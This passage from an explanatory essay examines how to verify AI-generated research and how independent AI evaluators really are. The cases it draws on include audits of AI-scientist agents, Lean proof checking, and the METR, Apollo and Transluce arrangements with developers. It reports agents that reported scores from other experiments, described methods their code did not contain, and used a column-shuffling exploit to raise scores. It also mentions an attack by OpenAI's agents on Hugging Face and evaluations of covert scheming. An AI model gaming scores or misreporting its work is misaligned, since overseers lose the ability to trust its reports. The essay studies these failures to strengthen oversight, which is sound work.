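3. *Reference verification* looks up every entry in the bibliography in academic databases.
4. *Method-code alignment* has language models compare the paper's method section with the code and vote again.

Five research agents, all using Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro, each wrote three papers on each of five problems in computer systems, such as moving data across cloud networks at the lowest cost. The table shows how many of the 75 papers, or of their references, failed each check.

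| System | Score not reproduced | Task rules broken | References not found | Method differs from code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI-Scientist v2 | 7 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 10 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 7 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 1 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 10 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 3 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 3 of 15 |
| Science One | 0 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 1 of 15 |

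Only 12 papers per system appear in the first column, because one problem's score depends on the speed of the hardware.

A failed re-run does not always mean the claim is false. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs crashed because they needed helper files that were missing when the researchers ran them separately. DeepScientist's one failure was a real error, because the paper treated a cost as a score where higher is better and presented the worst result as the best.

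Finding a reported score in the logs doesn't show that the submitted program earned it. In four of Sakana's seven failures, the paper reported a score from a different experiment than the one that produced the submitted program. A check that only looked for the number in the logs would have passed one paper's score of 25.39, although the submitted program had scored 22.79. The complaints company can prevent this by having the scoring program write a hash of the file it scored next to every score. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if the file changes.

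Science One records a source for each number as it writes. Of 639 numbers in its papers, 627 matched the log line recorded as their source, and at most four of the other 12 were real mismatches. But the matching rule allowed a 5% difference, so a reported accuracy of 90% would count as a match when the log had 86%.

Comparing the method with the code found problems that the other checks could not. One AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score within about 3% of the re-run, but it described a shortcut for estimating costs that the code did not contain. The code ran the full simulation at every step.

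*Beyond the Text* (2026) combines several of these checks. Its software turns each claim in a paper into a record of the data, settings, measure and reported result, then finds the code that should have produced the result and runs it. *VeriLoop* applies fixed rules first and then has a language model inspect the files. Seven of the 16 research projects it checked were defective. The rules blocked five, one for an incidental reason, and the model caught the other two. Sixteen projects are too few to give reliable rates, but applying the rules first makes sense because they take almost no compute.

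### Google as both auditor and contestant

Google designed the standard, the audit and Science One, the system that did best in the audit. Science One takes all its references from a database of publications, and it discards solutions flagged for breaking the rules before it chooses a winner. Its results therefore show that a system built to pass these checks can pass them, but they are weaker evidence of how its rivals would do if their makers had the same aim.

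Google's researchers also adapted the rival systems to the five problems. Sakana's system is designed to train machine learning models, and Meng and colleagues attribute most of its rule-breaking to the mismatch between that design and the problems. They advise leaving Sakana's system out of comparisons of rule-breaking and method descriptions.

The figures for rule-breaking are the least reliable. AI-Researcher's one violation was a program that shuffled data between columns to raise its score. According to the paper's appendix, programs by DeepScientist and Science One contained the same exploit. Two of the five judges flagged DeepScientist's program and one flagged Science One's, so the vote cleared both. If every known case counted, each of the three systems would have one violation in 15 papers. People confirmed the violations the judges flagged, but nobody searched systematically for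 ones the judges missed.

Google's public summary is less careful than the paper published in May. In the summary, *Science One Framework*, Meng and Pfister (2026) write that the system "led on all four integrity checks", although it tied for first on two. They also give "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers" as an example of how rival systems exaggerated their methods. In the paper, that phrase comes from Science One's own inaccurate description of its method, which was coded as a fixed routing rule and never called a language model.

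Still, anyone with the papers and files can repeat the re-runs and look up the references without trusting Google, and 42 missing references out of 201 is a large failure. Small differences between systems are much weaker evidence. Science One's 14 matching method sections out of 15 are not clearly better than AI-Researcher's 12, and even 12 successful re-runs out of 12 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22%.

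### Auditing the decisions behind a score

An audit can also examine the choices an agent made to reach its result. *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines* (Du, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2026) introduces an evaluator agent that reads the log of an automated machine learning run without intervening in it. The evaluator scores each decision on criteria such as suitability, consistency and risk, and flags decisions that score poorly.

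Real mistakes were too rare to test this and were unlabelled, so the researchers planted some. For each of five data sets, they made 15 of 25 decisions faulty. In some, the agent rescaled the data before splitting them, which lets the test data influence training. In others, it used the answer as an input or shuffled records whose time order mattered. The evaluator found 68 of the 75 faults and wrongly flagged 5 of the 50 sound decisions, for an F1 score of 0.919 out of 1.

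That figure looks better than it is, because 60% of the decisions were faulty. An evaluator that flagged every decision would have had an F1 of 0.75. If only 50 of 1,000 decisions in a real pipeline were faulty, an evaluator with the same error rates would catch about 45 and raise about 95 false alarms, so two out of three flags would be wrong. The planted faults were also textbook mistakes, each expected to leave a recognisable pattern in the scores, and most real faults are probably harder to spot.

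In a second test, the evaluator judged 60 short pieces of an agent's reasoning and got 75% right. It did worst when the stated reasoning did not match what the agent had done, catching only 6 of 12 such cases. Auditors who use a language model to compare a report with its code should expect a similar weakness.

Du and colleagues also looked for problems that a good overall score can hide, using models from AutoGluon, a conventional program for automated machine learning. One model of Californian house prices explained 86% of the variation in prices, but its typical error grew almost fivefold when 30% of the input values were missing. A model that predicted who survived the sinking of the *Titanic* was 96.9% accurate, but its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 28.8 points on average. The researchers also count a 46-point gap between the sexes in predicted survival as a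 risk, which seems doubtful because women did survive far more often than men.

None of these problems came from the planted faults, and the researchers did not measure how many of those faults an accuracy score would have missed. For a few important decisions, a more direct check is to change the decision and re-run everything after it. When Du and colleagues tried 45 alternatives, the final scores changed by 1.6% on average and by 8.3% at most.

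### How a proof checker separates the roles

A formal proof is a list of steps written so precisely that a program can check each one against fixed rules. In the proof language Lean, a small program called the kernel does the checking. The proof can come from any source, including an untrusted language model. If a step breaks the rules, the kernel rejects the proof.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) traces this design to the computer scientist Robin Milner, who let only the kernel create theorems, so that mistakes elsewhere in the software could not produce false ones. In 1997 George Necula applied a similar idea, called *proof-carrying code*, to programs from untrusted sources. The supplier sends a program with a proof that it obeys a safety rule, such as never reading memory that belongs to other programs. The recipient checks the proof before running the program, so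 does not need to trust the supplier.

Proof checking gives the cleanest separation between optimiser and verifier, because the checker's verdict does not depend on the prover's honesty or skill. Repeated attempts do not weaken the check, as they can weaken a test set. If a correct kernel rejects a million proofs and accepts the next, that proof is as sound as if it had been the only attempt.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

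On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not. The kernel had therefore never checked those three. OpenAI had warned in the release notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues," as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026).

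The withdrawals are weak statistical evidence for proof checking. All three came from a single error, and more than half the manuscripts had no Lean code, so the error could easily have fallen among those by chance. A better reason to trust the checked results is that Lean's kernel would have rejected a step with the wrong sign.

Lean code in a manuscript does not guarantee that its main result has been checked, either. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary in the paper. These gaps do not contradict OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which refers to formal versions of "many of the proofs" and promises more.

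### When the checked statement is not the intended one

A proof checker certifies the statement it receives, so someone has to check that this is the statement people care about. Xena gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows any natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

That mistake would do little harm, because a sound kernel would reject any attempted proof of the false statement. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. If the author accidentally adds a condition that no number can meet, the theorem is true but applies to no number, and the kernel accepts a proof of it.

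Longer statements are harder to check by eye. A recent formal proof classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry in algebra. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the relevant definitions. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math*, four days after OpenAI's release, that nobody had yet confirmed that the release's formal statements matched the original problems.

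Even when the statement is right, the formal proof may differ from the one in the paper. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that this happened with OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow. The mismatch does not make the formal theorem false, but the computer check does not verify the written argument. They also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing.

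*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) recommends settling the wording of a claim before the search for a proof begins and giving each reading of an ambiguous claim its own formal statement. In a small trial, its tools proved one reading of a claim and refuted the other. The complaints company could likewise decide in advance whether "accuracy" means the share of all messages that the classifier gets right or the share of complaints that it gets right.

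### Bugs in the checker

A prover that makes a million attempts may also find a bug in the kernel. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the proof used a bug in the kernel. The proof also passed an older version of nanoda, a separately written checker, through a different bug that nanoda's developers had already fixed. A third checker had the same bug as Lean because its author had copied that part of Lean's design.

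Machine Logic takes this as a sign that extra checkers are not worth the effort, and reports no known case where one caught an error that the main kernel had missed. De Moura points out that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs, and that users with up-to-date versions of both programs were safe. His argument seems stronger for important results, since the effort of running another checker is small compared with the harm of publishing a false theorem.

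De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean's developers have since added four more checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that its checking rules cannot accept a contradiction if ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close human supervision, and the original Lean kernel checked the proof. Mathematicians used con-leche in November 2026 to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner (2026), who created con-leche, adds in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless asked to.

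Checking a proof can also take a lot of computing power. Xena describes checking Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at the company's request. The author's own computer ran out of memory, and the check needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Which machine learning claims can be proved

A proof checker can certify a claim about a program or a mathematical object if someone can state the claim exactly. But most of what people want to know about a model also depends on the world outside the program. The table applies this to the complaints company.

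| Claim | Can a proof checker certify it? |
|---|---|
| A faster version of the scoring program gives the same result as the old one on every input. | Yes. Both programs are fully defined. |
| The system never closes a message containing the word "overheating" unread. | Yes, if ordinary code applies this rule after the classifier has run. |
| Replacing a word with a synonym from a fixed list never changes the classifier's answer. | In principle, but the work can become impractical for large models. |
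| The classifier gets 91% of these 5,000 labels right. | Yes, but re-running it is much easier. |
| The classifier will get about 91% of next month's messages right. | Only under assumptions about next month's messages. |
| The replies are tactful. | No. Nobody has an exact definition of tact. |

The company could prove a conditional claim about next month's messages. If the 5,000 test messages are independent random draws from the messages the classifier will receive, and nobody used them to build or choose the classifier, there is at least a 95% chance that the test accuracy is within 1.9 points of the true accuracy. This margin is wider than the usual estimate of about 0.8 points because it holds whatever the true accuracy is. A proof checker can confirm the theorem, but only people who know how the company collected the messages can say whether its conditions hold.

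The rule about overheating is a better candidate for a proof, because it holds however badly the classifier performs. But the rule does not cover a complaint that the toaster "gets so hot it burned the counter". Someone who reads real complaints has to notice the omission and add such wording to the rule before anyone proves it.

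## Who appoints and pays the verifier: evidence from audit and outside AI evaluation

If the complaints company wants to close messages unread, someone outside the project should test the classifier first. Suppose the engineering manager hires an outside firm to do this. The firm draws the test set, keeps the labels on its own machines and runs its own scoring code, so neither the agent nor the engineer can interfere with the measurement. But the manager, whose bonus depends on the classifier, chose the firm, pays its invoice, decides whether to hire it again and reads the draft report before anyone else.

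A manager who can choose the verifier can defeat the technical precautions through that choice alone. Suppose the classifier misses too many complaints about overheating appliances, and any one firm has a 20% chance of passing it anyway. If the manager asks five firms and shows the directors only the best report, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, assuming the firms' errors are independent. The manager is searching among verifiers in the same way that the overnight agent searched among its 50 versions of the classifier.

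Payment and the prospect of further work have a slower effect. A firm that wants next year's contract has a reason to settle doubtful cases in the manager's favour, and its staff may do so without noticing. Even if the firm tests honestly, a manager who can edit the report can delete the faults it finds. The managerial and financial independence in IEEE 1012 is meant to prevent these problems. Evidence on how much such independence matters comes mostly from accounting and pollution control, where outside checks have a longer history.

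### Enron's auditor

In 2000 Enron, a Texas energy company, paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for consulting and other services. In February 2001 a group of Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, and decided to do so. According to an internal email that congressional investigators later released, they talked about Enron's dealings with partnerships run by its own chief financial officer and the possibility that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year.

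As an internal check, Andersen had a group of technical experts outside the Enron team advise on difficult accounting questions. One of them, Carl Bass, objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters. That November, Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million, and in December it filed for bankruptcy.

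Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred firms that audit a public company from also doing any of the following for it:

- keeping its books or designing its financial information systems
- valuing its assets or doing its actuarial work
- running its internal audit
- acting as its managers or recruiters
- acting as its broker, investment adviser or investment bank
- providing legal services, or expert services unrelated to the audit.

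An auditor that had provided services such as bookkeeping or valuation to a client would end up checking its own figures. Other services would make the auditor part of the client's management or an advocate for it. Auditors could still do tax work if the client's audit committee approved it in advance.

The Act also took the choice of auditor away from executives and gave an audit committee of independent directors the power to appoint, pay and oversee the auditor. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to another partner after five years. A firm may not audit a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. A new public board inspects audit firms.

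However, the client still pays for the audit. Enron's audit fee was $25 million, so a ban on consulting would still have left Andersen with nearly half of its Enron income to lose. Evidence from the time is also mixed on whether consulting was the main problem. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies paying their auditors more for other services showed more signs of managing their earnings. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no link between such fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might fail. Both studies compared companies that had chosen their own arrangements, so neither could isolate the effect of the fees.

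### A randomised trial of auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants had to commission a yearly pollution audit from a private auditor. The plants chose and paid the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change these rules for a random half of 473 plants over two years. For this half:

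1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, set in advance.
3. Engineers re-measured a random sample of the auditor's readings, about a fifth of them, soon after the audit. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
4. In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how accurate the readings were.

The other half kept the old system. The researchers had engineers re-measure pollution at some of those plants too, so they could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

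Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% did. Many reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not.

The plants with the new auditing rules also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. This makes sense because the regulator mainly punished extreme violations, so an honest audit put those plants at the greatest risk of punishment.

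The trial's results can be credited only to the package as a whole, because every plant in the treatment group got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, and no group got only one of them. Pay for accuracy was added a year later, but for all the auditors in the treatment group at once, so its effect cannot be cleanly separated from other changes between the two years. The trial therefore does not prove the value of central payment alone. An auditor who gets a flat fee and expects no back-check could still save money by making up readings instead of visiting the plant.

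Some auditors in the trial worked for plants in both groups during the same period, and they reported more honestly under the new rules. They evidently knew how to measure pollution, so the false readings under the old system came from incentives rather than incompetence.

Honest information also has limited value if nobody acts on it well. In a related trial, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four researchers had Gujarat's regulator inspect some plants twice as often, with the extra inspections assigned at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The researchers suggest that the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits inspectors chose themselves.

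The complaints company can copy the back-checks at little cost. If the outside firm labels 2,000 test messages, the company can have someone else relabel a random 400 of them and tell the firm about this in advance. The directors, rather than the manager, can choose the firm. Random assignment is harder because it requires several qualified firms and a body with the authority to assign them.

### Fees, access and the right to publish

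Developers of large AI models also hire or invite outside evaluators. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. This is better than paying for a favourable report, but assessors still have an incentive to please the developer so that they are invited back. Gujarat's random assignment of auditors largely removed that incentive.

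METR, a nonprofit, accepts no payment for this work. It does accept access to models and free use of them, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It also has other income, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

METR therefore depends much less on developers for money than Andersen did on Enron, but it still depends on them for access. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that METR's work relies on "strong working relationships with companies", and that this affected the design of the exercise. For example, METR offered companies a "silent exit option", which suggests that they could withdraw without a public announcement.

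Some developers have also controlled what evaluators may publish. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 required assessors to get its written approval before publishing. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the resulting post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers know that OpenAI could have blocked a finding but cannot tell whether it did.

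### Evaluators inside the company

An *embedded evaluator* works inside a developer's offices or systems, with some of the access its staff have. Supporters of embedding argue that testing a finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which happened long before there was a final version to test. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, also argues that many risks depend on how well a company monitors its own models, and that an outsider cannot judge this by sending questions to a finished model.

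After details of the attack came out, both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give evaluators access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It also said that independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had used the same phrase, "employee-like access", in September. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four assessors. Their tasks and terms differ considerably:

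| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
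| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with no published results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of such an agreement. OpenAI pays for computing but pays Transluce nothing. It approves individual Transluce staff and decides on each request for more access. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. Disputes can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives the complete report. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

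*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says that Apollo may also publicly explain its working conditions and their limits. The terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. This is an improvement on the approval OpenAI required in June.

Critics object mainly to the limits on access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can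 publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and considers the assessors credible, but thinks it falls well short of Altman's promise. The critics are right on that point, since Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

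Limited access may still be enough to answer the narrower questions in the agreements. Transluce can probably assess a set of tests without reading Slack. The rule that employees must go through the company first seems more damaging, because it may discourage worried employees from speaking, and they can often point an assessor to a problem that nobody thought to put in the agreement.

Goodfire's role looks more like consulting than auditing. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but if Goodfire later certified them, it would be checking a system it had helped to build, and Sarbanes-Oxley bars accountants from combining those two roles.

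### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026, METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The work shows what an outsider with good access can find and how little of it the public may get to see. This speed-up matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may leave outsiders less time to examine each model.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its public risk report in August, described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. METR also read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from data in the private report that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

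The public sentence was accurate in a narrow sense, since 1.97 is less than two, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3 or 1.5. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

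METR published its own estimate the same day in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that the team would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or three times the old one. The main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

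The benchmark scores were only part of the evidence, and readers cannot see most of the rest. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it did this to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and to say whether they affected important findings.

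A committee of the British House of Commons then asked about the redactions. On 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused to give the committee the unredacted report (White, 2026). White wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. White called this "a trade-off" that the company was still assessing.

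Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how to speed up AI research would help its competitors and could add to the risk METR was studying. The redactions also protect Anthropic commercially, and an outsider cannot tell which motive decided any particular deletion. METR's access was still valuable because it revealed how close the private estimate was to two, which readers could not have discovered from the public report.

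Because of the redactions, the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR does not profit from Anthropic's models, but nobody outside the two organisations can check METR's judgement. A back-check like Gujarat's could help without making any secrets public. A second evaluator, chosen by neither Anthropic nor METR, could examine the redacted evidence behind a random sample of METR's findings and report whether the evidence supports them.

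### AEF-1 and its critics

An evaluator's conflicts of interest matter more when people have to take its judgement on trust. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR and Transluce, has written a standard that covers such conflicts, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Two of its conditions are that the developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator and that the evaluator discloses potential conflicts of interest, such as shares in the developer or its competitors. One checklist item is whether any staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor.

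The Forum has also called on developers to use evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that the Forum's own members qualify, because billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react to an environmental evaluator with the same ties to BP and Shell.

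People involved in the Forum's work responded by pointing him to AEF-1. In a second post, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, went through the standard and listed what he considers its loopholes:

- *Recent and future jobs.* The checklist asks only about simultaneous employment. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who is negotiating a job there, can truthfully answer no. By contrast, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.
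- *Competitors.* The ban on control covers only the developer being evaluated. A rival's shareholding must be disclosed, but AEF-1 does not expressly forbid a rival from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. Bak-Coleman adds that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.
- *Future access.* An evaluator may soften a report for fear of not being invited back.
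- *Donors.* The people who fund an evaluator may own stakes in AI companies without anyone having to disclose them.

One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during the assessment, yet the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own list of disclosures, so readers could find out about the discussions. AEF-1 also has a general rule that evaluators must disclose relevant conflicts, and METR seems to have followed it. But conscientious evaluators will disclose such conflicts anyway, so a checklist is most useful for those who are less conscientious. Adding a question about employment in the past four years and any pending job offers would take almost no effort.

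Bak-Coleman shows that these organisations have many ties to the industry, but he does not show that the ties changed any result. METR has published several findings unfavourable to Anthropic. In May, for example, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same kind of risk, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. But Andersen's experts also objected to some of Enron's accounting, so METR's published criticism does not rule out that it would have been harsher without the ties.

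Some ties between evaluators and developers are hard to avoid, because people who know how to evaluate the largest models have often worked for the companies that build them. Disclosure also does little about evaluators' dependence on developers for future access. Every evaluator that wants to keep working has this conflict, so declaring it does not help anyone choose between them. That dependence would ease only if someone other than the developer decided who gets access.

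### Hiding the test from the developer and the model from the tester

Some evaluations do not need deep access. An evaluator may only want to know how a model answers a set of secret questions. But the developer usually runs the model, so it receives the questions and could train on them. The alternative is for the developer to give the evaluator the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, which are the developer's most valuable secret.

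In August 2026, Google DeepMind tried to avoid both risks with what it calls a double-blind evaluation of its model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the evaluators' questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the answers either. One evaluator, AVERI, used unreleased questions from the industry group MLCommons, and the other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used its own.

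The model and the questions are brought together inside an *enclave*, a protected part of a computer designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read its memory. OpenMined's PySyft software manages the process. Each side submits its confidential material and approves the code that will run. An enclave generally proves what code it is running by issuing a signed statement that contains a hash of that code. Each side releases the key to its encrypted material only if the hash matches the code it approved. The approved code then puts the questions to the model.

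This separates the two sides of an outside evaluation much as the complaints company separated its classifier from its labels. The guarantee is stronger because the two sides have to trust the hardware and the approved code rather than each other's staff. In the pilot, however, the enclaves ran on Google's own cloud. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, used only public material.

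A double-blind evaluation protects the questions, but the developer still controls much else. Google chose which model to offer, and it picked a small one. If the evaluator reuses the questions and the developer sees the overall scores, the developer can slowly learn about the test from those scores, as the overnight agent could. The enclave also cannot show how the company uses the model internally or responds to warnings, which embedded evaluators want to study. For a simple benchmark, though, the enclave avoids most of the trade-off between access and independence.

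### The trade-off between access and independence

An evaluator can also avoid depending on developers by testing only what is public. METR lists 15 reports on particular models since 2023, and it produced 12 of them in partnership with the developers. The three it wrote without any company's involvement covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone could download. No company could redact those reports, but METR also could not ask anyone how the models had behaved during training.

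A company that gives evaluators access voluntarily can also withdraw it. If evaluators insisted on publishing everything, some developers would probably refuse them access, and the public would then have only the developers' own reports. This is a good argument for accepting some redactions, but a weaker one for letting a company approve conclusions or decide which employees may talk to evaluators, because those powers let it hide the problems evaluators are there to find. Legislators could strengthen evaluators' position by requiring access, as they already require companies to have their accounts audited.

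### Whether companies act on the findings

Companies sometimes change their work after an outside review. Before OpenAI released its downloadable gpt-oss models in 2025, it trained versions of them to be as dangerous as possible to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do. Outside assessors reviewed the method, and OpenAI changed it in response. It also recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. In the same year, Anthropic made several revisions to a report on the risk of sabotage by its models while METR (2025) was reviewing it. METR also revised its review, so the exchange could influence the evaluator as much as the company.

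The record on research acceleration is less clear. METR criticised Anthropic's February report in May, and in November it questioned part of the same section in the August report. On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. Given the timing, METR's review may have played a part, but Anthropic could have reached the same conclusion without it.

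In all these cases, the company changed a method, a document or a formal status. None shows a company making a major sacrifice, such as delaying a release, because of what an outsider found. Companies also have more reason to publicise the advice they took than the advice they ignored. The Gujarat researchers could measure whether the new system reduced pollution because only some plants had it. Nobody has run a comparable trial with AI developers, and there are too few large developers for one to work well.

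Evaluators and developers also have to agree on what happens between a finding and its publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but delaying an embarrassing statistic helps only the company, because there is nothing to fix.

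The complaints company can settle this in its contract with the outside firm before anyone knows the result. The directors could agree that if the classifier catches fewer than 95% of the overheating complaints in the test, the classifier will go back to sorting the inbox and staff will read every message until a new version passes on new data. The firm should send its result to the directors and the manager on the same day. The manager could still argue that 95% is too strict, but would have to persuade the directors before the test.
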